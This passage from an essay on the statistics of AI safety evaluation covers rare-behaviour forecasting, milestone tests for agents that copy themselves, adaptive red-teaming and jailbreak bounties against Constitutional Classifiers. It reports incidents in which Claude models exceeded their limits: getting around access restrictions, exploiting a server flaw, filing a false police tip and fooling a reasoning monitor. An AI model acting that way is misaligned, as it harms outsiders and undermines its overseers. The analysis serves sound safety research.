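Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with conventional software. The reliability of an operating system varied greatly from one site to another, and nobody could predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. But they knew of industrial projects that had built representative tests and confirmed the predictions in later use. Such tests are easier to build when a program's users and tasks are stable, and even then the result applies only to a limited amount of future use.

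### What evaluators should report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 entries for each category of harm, to be completed before a clean result goes into a safety case. The main ones are:

- the harm, the threat it represents, and the procedure used to look for it
- what counts as one trial, how many there were, and how many failed
- how many responses the evaluator sampled per prompt, and how strongly the results are correlated
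- the upper limit on the failure rate, with and without an adjustment for correlation
- q1, with the positive control that produced it, and q0 or an upper limit on it
- the likelihood ratio, and the ratio required for release given the costs and prior odds
- how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use, and how the model does against new types of attack
- the strongest claim that the test supports

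If the harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect, the evaluator should say so and name the other evidence behind the decision. In nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of failures and the number of trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the documents reported the correlations.

Kaur says companies already have all the data the template requires. They do have the counts, but not q0, which Kaur elsewhere admits is hard to estimate, or the distance from real attacks, for which there is no public data. An evaluator could leave those two entries blank and still give readers enough to calculate the upper limit.

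*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has a simpler requirement with a similar purpose. A report must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the evaluators committed to that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. An evaluator who can't name such a result has no reason to call the test severe. Committing in advance also prevents a developer from deciding, after a few failures, that those failures don't count.

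## From a test session to deployment

Finding no failures on 520 prompts puts a model's failure rate below 0.57%, provided that the prompts resemble real use. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people will use the model and how often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

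### Small rates and large numbers

If a model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100,000, the model would pass all 520 prompts 99.5% of the time. But in a million uses it would fail ten times on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or 99.995%.

A developer may tolerate ten failures in a million uses if each is a rude reply, but wants none if each is a working recipe for a nerve agent. To show with 95% confidence that a million uses have less than a 5% chance of producing even one failure, a tester would need about 58 million trials without a failure. At these thresholds, the test must be about 58 times as large as the deployment, whatever the deployment's size, because that is the ratio of log 0.05 to log 0.95. Such a test is infeasible for a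 model that answers billions of queries, so developers have to learn more from each trial or rely on further assumptions, and forecasting rare behaviours involves both.

### Scoring the prompts that passed

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a prompt that drew a refusal may have had one chance in a thousand of drawing a harmful answer, or one in a trillion. An ordinary test counts both as passes. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for each query and call it the query's *elicitation probability*. (An elicitation rate, by contrast, describes a whole test procedure and so averages over its prompts.)

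Researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they chose one short harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could calculate, without generating any text, how likely a query was to produce exactly that answer.

The forecast starts from a small sample, say 1,000 queries:

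1. Calculate each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability always gives a higher score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, which here are the top 1%.
3. For each of the ten, take the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Plot it against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one query in 100,000. Read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

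On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the most dangerous query by a constant factor. Suppose the probability threshold for the top query in 100 is 10^−12, and for the top query in 1,000 it is 10^−8. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, and under the forecast it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
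|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−12 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10^−8 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 215,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 235 |

In this invented example, a tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once, or even a thousand times, would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 235 tries.

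### Why the line should be straight

The method borrows from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that for their scores it is the *Gumbel distribution*. With location μ and scale β, the chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is

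1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε, the whole expression is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm, −x/β + μ/β, is a straight line in x. The team also shows that if the largest score has this shape, the individual scores have the same kind of tail, so it makes sense to fit a line to the top ten scores.

They expect a Gumbel shape by analogy with language model training. When developers train with more computation, the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous is also a form of optimisation, and the loss, like −log p, is a negative log probability, so −log p for the most dangerous query might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether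 the line holds. It will underestimate the danger if the true tail is heavier than a Gumbel tail, and overestimate the danger if the scores have a ceiling.

The top ten scores also can't reveal a kind of query too rare to be among them. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including one, and a line fitted to the other queries' scores gives no information about the trick. The random runs that never reached the cart's wall had the same problem.

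### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, and their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also varied the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment from 10,000 to 90,000, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying both. Across all these settings, their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

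The Gumbel method's average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A rival method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. The bell curve did worse because it relied on typical queries, which carry little information about the most dangerous ones.

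Forecasts from 1,000 queries to 90,000 were still off by a factor of about 16 on average. If most of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, as the 86% figure suggests, some of the others must have been off by a factor of hundreds.

The team also forecast the chance that at least one of n different queries draws the harmful answer when each is sent once. This is the formula from the start of the section with a separate probability for each query:

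1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance, the overall chance is 99.3%. Forecasts that extrapolated this risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. For a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the key word more than half the time. Even this check measures harm only roughly, because a key word can appear in a useless answer. It also requires generating at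 least a million answers.

Another test of the method covered ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. Developers most need a forecast when no set of instructions in the sample has made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

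All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's replies or users find new uses for the model. The tests extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation, but they did not test that in their experiments. They also used models from 2024, so a developer would have to check the line again on current ones.

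*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Davidov and colleagues that puts a lower limit on how many answers a model will generate before its first unsafe one. In another method, by Wang and colleagues, testers sample whole conversations from a specified random process and bound the chance that one of them produces a catastrophic reply.

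### Agents that must pass several milestones

An AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, may have to succeed at several things in turn before it can cause serious harm. To copy itself onto a new computer, for example, it might have to get money, rent a server and install its own files there. An agent that is bad at all of these would almost never reach the last step in a test, so evaluators divide the task into *milestones*, set up the situation at the start of each one, and run the agent from there several times.

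If the agent fails every time, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the result a *clean sheet*. How much a clean sheet proves about deployment depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Their example has four milestones, with ten failures at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before evaluators can no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

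| What happens after a failure | Attempts with a risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| The agent goes back to the start | 169 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

As with the 520 clean prompts, the calculation starts with the highest rate that fits the test. Here p is the chance of passing each milestone, there are 40 attempts, and 97.5% confidence makes the cut-off 2.5%, or one in 40, instead of 5%:

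p = 1 − 40^(−1/40) ≈ 0.0881

The four success rates could differ, but equal rates are the worst case because they make the product of the four largest for a given chance of 40 failures.

An agent that goes back to the start after each failure has to pass four milestones in a row. That run of successes can end at attempt 4, attempt 5 and so on up to attempt B, which gives it B − 3 possible positions. The run succeeds at any one position with probability at most p^4. Adding these up, the chance of completing the task is at most

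p^4(B − 3)

Here p^4 is about 0.00006024, so the sum is just under 1% for B = 169 (166 × p^4) and just over 1% for B = 170 (167 × p^4). The sum slightly overstates the risk because a new run can start only after a failure has ended the last one. A computer-assisted proof that allows for this raises the limit to 185 attempts, the most the same test results can support.

The four milestones together give much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Ten failures at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. But if the rate were 31% at all four, the chance that all 40 attempts would fail would be one in 2.56 million.

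Now suppose that the agent keeps its progress after a failure, so it needs only four successes in total. With p = 0.0881, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the risk stays below 1% only up to 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, the chance is over 99.9%. The same test results are therefore compatible with a risk below 1% under one rule and near-certain completion under the other.

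The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts doubles it if each failure resets the task, but multiplies it by about 16 if progress is kept. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many test failures are needed to show, again with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, that the risk over a million attempts is below 0.01%. About 1,200 are needed if failures reset the task and about 16 million if they don't. With a checkpoint halfway, the required number of test failures grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. They also show that when the risk is small and every milestone counts equally, as it does under these rules, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones.

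Evaluators therefore need to know what remains after an agent fails in real use. An agent that has opened an account or stolen a password usually still has it when the next step goes wrong. An operator could wipe the agent's files and memory after each failure, but this wouldn't close an account it had opened on someone else's website.

The 40 failures come from a real evaluation. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong reported that both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone of one such task. Both models are long out of date, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show what current agents can do.

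### When success in deployment is more likely than in the test

These limits hold only if, whatever the agent has already done in deployment, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared starting point in the test. The agent must also have no way to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between test and deployment the *transport assumption* and stress that the milestone test does not check it.

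Estimating an agent's success rate on a complete task from separate milestones can give the wrong result. An agent that rented a server itself may know things about it that the prepared situation left out. An agent with a memory may learn from its earlier failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and others, which found that estimates from separate milestones can be lower than the success rate of complete runs.

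Matching success rates on average isn't enough. For example, an agent might have two attempts at a task with two milestones and keep its progress between attempts. A hidden variable equals 1 in a fraction r of deployments, where every attempt succeeds, and 0 in the rest, where every attempt fails.

An evaluator who tests each milestone from a fresh start will find a success rate of r at both. If the evaluator assumes the attempts are independent, they will estimate that the agent completes the task with probability r². But the agent completes the task whenever the hidden variable equals 1, which has probability r. With r = 1%, the evaluator expects one completion in 10,000 deployments and gets one in 100. More tests of the same kind would measure r more precisely but would not correct the assumption of independence.

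The hidden variable could be whether the user supplies expert advice, or whether the agent recognises that it is in a test. An evaluator could discover the link between the two milestones by letting successful runs continue, because an agent that had passed the first milestone would then pass the second every time instead of 1% of the time. This check is impossible when no run has succeeded.

A limit that doesn't assume independence follows from earlier work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software components, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues discuss. If the attempts can be linked in any way, testing the milestones separately gives no stronger evidence than testing the whole task. The 40 failures are then no better evidence than 40 failed complete runs, which would put the chance of completing the task in one run below about 9%. With the transport assumption, the limit is 0.006%, so nearly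 all of the apparent safety comes from that assumption.

### Failures in use, and who notices them

After release, every use of a model is a further trial with real users and real tasks. These trials avoid the problem that test prompts differ from real ones, and there are far more of them than in any test. But a use without a reported failure counts as a clean trial only if someone would have noticed a failure.

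Unnoticed failures require the same correction as harmful replies that a judge misses. If people notice a share d of all failures and report none in N uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(dN). For a million uses, that limit is 3 in a million if people notice every failure, but 3 in 10,000 if they notice one in a hundred.

Failures can go unnoticed for months even inside the company that runs the model. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real systems:

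- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

The sensitive form was a police tip line. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the form as someone who might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model claimed to have seen a person "matching the description", although the page described no suspect.

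Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of the instructions could therefore have passed the run, because the fault lay partly in the instructions themselves.

The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and no one had passed it on to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable"; press accounts put the delay at two months. Until Anthropic found the run, anyone counting failures would have counted it as a success.

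The delay is more worrying as evidence about detection because this happened in a test, and Anthropic had the transcript all along. When a customer's agent fills in a form on a third party's website, the customer may not check the entry, the website's owner may not know that an AI wrote it, and the developer may never see the conversation.

We also can't tell from the report how common such actions are. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts examined and the share of runs in which incidents occurred. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But most of them came from a review of transcripts that began in July and is still under way, so the total could rise.

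### How good was the search?

Anthropic's earlier searches allow a rough estimate of d. In September 2026, Anthropic described four more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The first search found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the company believed Claude might have had internet access. That selection left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and in August the company found the fourth incident, from January, among them.

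Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found all four known incidents again but no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the search finds nearly all incidents. If it detected each incident independently with a probability of 47%, it would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). On this evidence alone, the search might miss half of all such incidents. It could miss a larger share of incidents unlike these four, since the people who designed it already knew what these four looked like.

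Some failures are also harder to detect for reasons connected with the failure itself. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. Of the three incidents Anthropic had analysed in depth, the monitor would have caught two but missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. A single average value of d would hide this weakness. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

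Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution, but it has now built one. In a reconstruction of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Turning an incident into a test resembles the loop in program synthesis that adds each counterexample to the tests later candidates must pass. Such tests help with failures already found, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and calls building tests that represent deployment an open research problem.

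Jones and colleagues suggest a way to learn from real use before anything goes wrong. A developer could measure the elicitation probabilities of the queries that users actually send, track the highest ones, and forecast how long the deployment can continue at low risk. The sample would then match the deployment being forecast, and the developer could refit the line as users' habits changed. But the developer must first decide which behaviour to measure, and before July few people would have thought to measure how likely a model was to send false tips to the police.

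After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the report. If the developers had those cases when they built the tools, this is like testing a simulator on the same 40 runs that produced it, and they would need new cases to measure how much the tools miss. Switching off the internet protects outsiders, but it also makes the evaluations less like deployment, where customers' agents still fill in forms on real websites.

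## Red teams that adapt

Someone who wants harmful help from an AI model changes their request when the model refuses, based on how the last attempt failed. An *adaptive attack* is a search in which the attacker chooses each attempt based on the defence and earlier attempts. A red team that attacks adaptively imitates real misuse better than a fixed test set does, but we can't count its attempts as we would count separate prompts, because later attempts depend on earlier ones.

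### The campaign is the trial

Suppose an expert spends a week sending a model 100 prompts and gets nothing harmful. If the prompts were independent trials, this result would put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. But the expert writes the fiftieth prompt after seeing 49 refusals, so it may have a much better chance of working than the first. Or all 100 prompts may have tried one idea that could never have worked on this model, in which case the last 99 refusals add almost no evidence to the first.

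As with the cart and the wall, the chance that the whole search fails is a product with one factor for each attempt. But the factors now differ from one attempt to the next, and nobody knows any of them.

A tester can independently repeat only the whole *campaign*. In a campaign, one person or team works with stated tools, knowledge and time until they succeed or the time runs out. By the same calculation as for prompts, one campaign without a success rules out only success rates above 95% per campaign. Ten such campaigns rule out rates above 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out a rate of 5%. Positive controls also take more work, because the evaluator has to run whole campaigns against models known to be unsafe.

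### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers first learned how little a non-adaptive test proves by studying image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They cite, among other papers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

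Nasr and colleagues think the field overlooked this lesson when it turned to language models. They ran adaptive attacks against 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were defences against jailbreaks, and others were against *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

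| Defence | What it does | Success of earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Add wording that stresses the user's real task | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks each input with a hidden test | near 0% | every case tried |

Filters, which screen text before or after the model handles it, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Against a defence called MELON, attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. That difference supports Shah and colleagues' proposal to give red teams full knowledge of the safeguards.

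The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence. On a subset of cases chosen for comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

These results show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks was very weak evidence of security, since defences that were later broken had achieved it too. They don't show what share of all defences would be broken, because the researchers chose the 12, gave themselves large computing budgets, and used whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The researchers also say that they weren't measuring how hard each defence was to break, so one of the 12 might still deter someone with little time or money. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can do no more than try as hard as possible to break a defence and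 fail.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually full record of adaptive attacks on one family of defences, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that read what the user sends and what the main model writes, and block exchanges that look like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions, because it expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

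*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. The researchers invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants were told how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered.

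How clear-cut this result is depends on how much detail an answer needs to count. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. If an answer has to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the classifiers, which let the model write up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the output. They didn't count it, which is reasonable if the claim is about the classifiers. But it would have refuted a claim about the whole system, because an attacker can exploit an installation mistake as well as a flaw in the classifiers.

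The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. No red team could break a system that refuses everything, so a clean result means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In their tests, automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

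### The public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public attempt to jailbreak a guarded model from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

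If the challenge had lasted five days, it would have ended with another clean result. The successes may have come late because participants were learning from their failures. The prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day may also have helped.

The first clean result was never strong enough to rule this out. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours will find none 28% of the time. If each participant counts as one campaign, one success among 339 is a rate of about 0.3%, and 183 campaigns without a success exclude only rates above 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed. Anthropic also notes that its automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions.

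### The successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties on four systems. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. In the paper's table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets the system to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
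|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, with a cheap screen first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but that result was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

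The production version has the best record and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but it had the shortest search, an estimated 1,736 hours. People found a universal jailbreak for the previous generation about once in 174,000 attempts. At that rate, a search of 198,000 attempts would find none 32% of the time, so the absence of universal jailbreaks favours the new system over the old by a factor of about three at most. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence, since at the old rate a search this short would find at most one only about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

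Anthropic wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the production version. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported a successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that took about $330 and 660,000 queries.

The pattern continued when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) reports that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A separate technique prompted US export controls. The model was available again by the start of July, with a new classifier that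 blocks that technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

That last figure is for a technique the developers already knew. MetaSecAlign had blocked 98% of known attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke it. To show that the classifier also stops techniques nobody has tried, Anthropic would need something like a proof about the classifier.

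### When every campaign misses the same fault

A developer cannot rely on repetition to make up for a weak search, because red-team campaigns are not independent. Red-teamers read the same papers, use the same tools and often work from the same brief, so they may all miss the same fault.

Let b be the probability that all the campaigns share a blind spot that hides the model's fault. In that case, every campaign comes back clean. Otherwise, with probability 1 − b, each campaign independently finds the fault with probability q and misses it with probability 1 − q. An unacceptable model therefore passes n campaigns with probability

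b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n

With more campaigns, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. The table uses b = 0.1 and q = 0.9. Its middle column shows what a developer would calculate by taking the 19% chance of passing one campaign and assuming the campaigns are independent.

| Clean campaigns | Chance of passing if they were independent | Chance of passing with a possible shared blind spot |
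|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 10.0% |

After five campaigns, a developer who assumes they are independent is wrong by a factor of about 400. The first two campaigns provided nearly all the benefit. Clean results can shift the odds by at most a factor of ten here, however many campaigns the developer runs.

Adding a red team with different blind spots helps more than repeating a campaign with the same team. If a second team has the same b and q but its blind spots are independent of the first team's, one campaign from each leaves a 3.6% chance that the unacceptable model passes, compared with 10.9% for two campaigns from the same team. This is a reason to bring in outsiders as well as to repeat the search. In practice, two teams' blind spots will usually overlap, so the gain will be smaller.

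Nobody can measure b by running more of the same campaigns, because a shared blind spot produces the same clean results as a safe model. Positive controls can help, but only if they include faults the team wouldn't think of. A team that plants its own faults will tend to plant ones it already knows how to find. The experts who broke the two-stage classifiers may have had a method that lay in the bounty's blind spot, or they may have been better at the same work. These explanations have different remedies, and the published result doesn't show which is right.

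### What red-teamers are told to look for

Shared instructions are one plausible source of a shared blind spot. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Some just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. They also ranged from defining harm in detail to not defining it at all.

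To find out how much this matters, they rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

Feffer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they added a specific example. The differences were larger for some models. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. A red team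 told to look for one particular catastrophe might therefore find less than a team with vaguer instructions, and report the model as safer.

Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Both comparisons are weaker evidence, because the examples and definitions came with the original five templates, which also differed in other ways.

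The study used one main attacker and one automated judge, though the patterns held when the team repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as attacker. It used no human red-teamers, who might infer more from a brief than it states, or ignore it. Most of the differences are also too small to affect whether a long campaign finds a successful attack. At a success rate of either 14.4% or 21.7%, 100 independent attacks would almost certainly include at least one success.

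The effect matters more for harms that the instructions leave out. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for. They found that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31). They want developers to publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them if the exact text would help attackers.

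### Measuring the attacker's effort

Red teams keep finding jailbreaks in systems that passed earlier tests, so "no jailbreak exists" is a poor foundation for a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and how much harm would still result. The safety case can still hold after a successful attack, provided the attack took enough work.

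The hypothetical developer in the example starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a *novice* would need, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds to their hours the time it would take to get a new one, which a separate team measures. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

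An "uplift model" uses this effort to estimate risk. It also requires estimates of how long novices will keep trying and how their chance of success grows with time, with and without the AI. In the following small example, which uses invented numbers, 100 novices attempt to cause some large-scale harm and the safeguards take three months to get past.

| How long they persist | Novices | Chance of success without the AI | With the unguarded AI | With the guarded AI |
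|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 9 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 years | 1 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| **Expected successes** | **100** | **0.019** | **0.230** | **0.085** |

The novices who persist for one month give up before they get any help. Those who persist for six months have three months left to use the AI, and the most patient one has 21 months. The unguarded AI adds 0.211 expected successes to what would have happened anyway, and the guarded AI adds 0.066, so the safeguards remove about two thirds of the added risk even though they can be broken. The developer multiplies the added expected successes by the harm each success would cause, then compares the resulting expected harm with a threshold set in advance.

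Clymer and colleagues combine the calculation with three policies. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Red-teaming continues after release, and the red team looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as users would. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the risk reaches it.

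This is the most useful thing a developer can do with a red team's results, because successful and failed campaigns both contribute to the estimate. A 100-hour campaign that finds no jailbreak adds a point to the curve, as does a jailbreak that took 30 hours. The estimate also offers one way to relate the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk, a problem that Shah and colleagues left open.

### Objections to the effort curve

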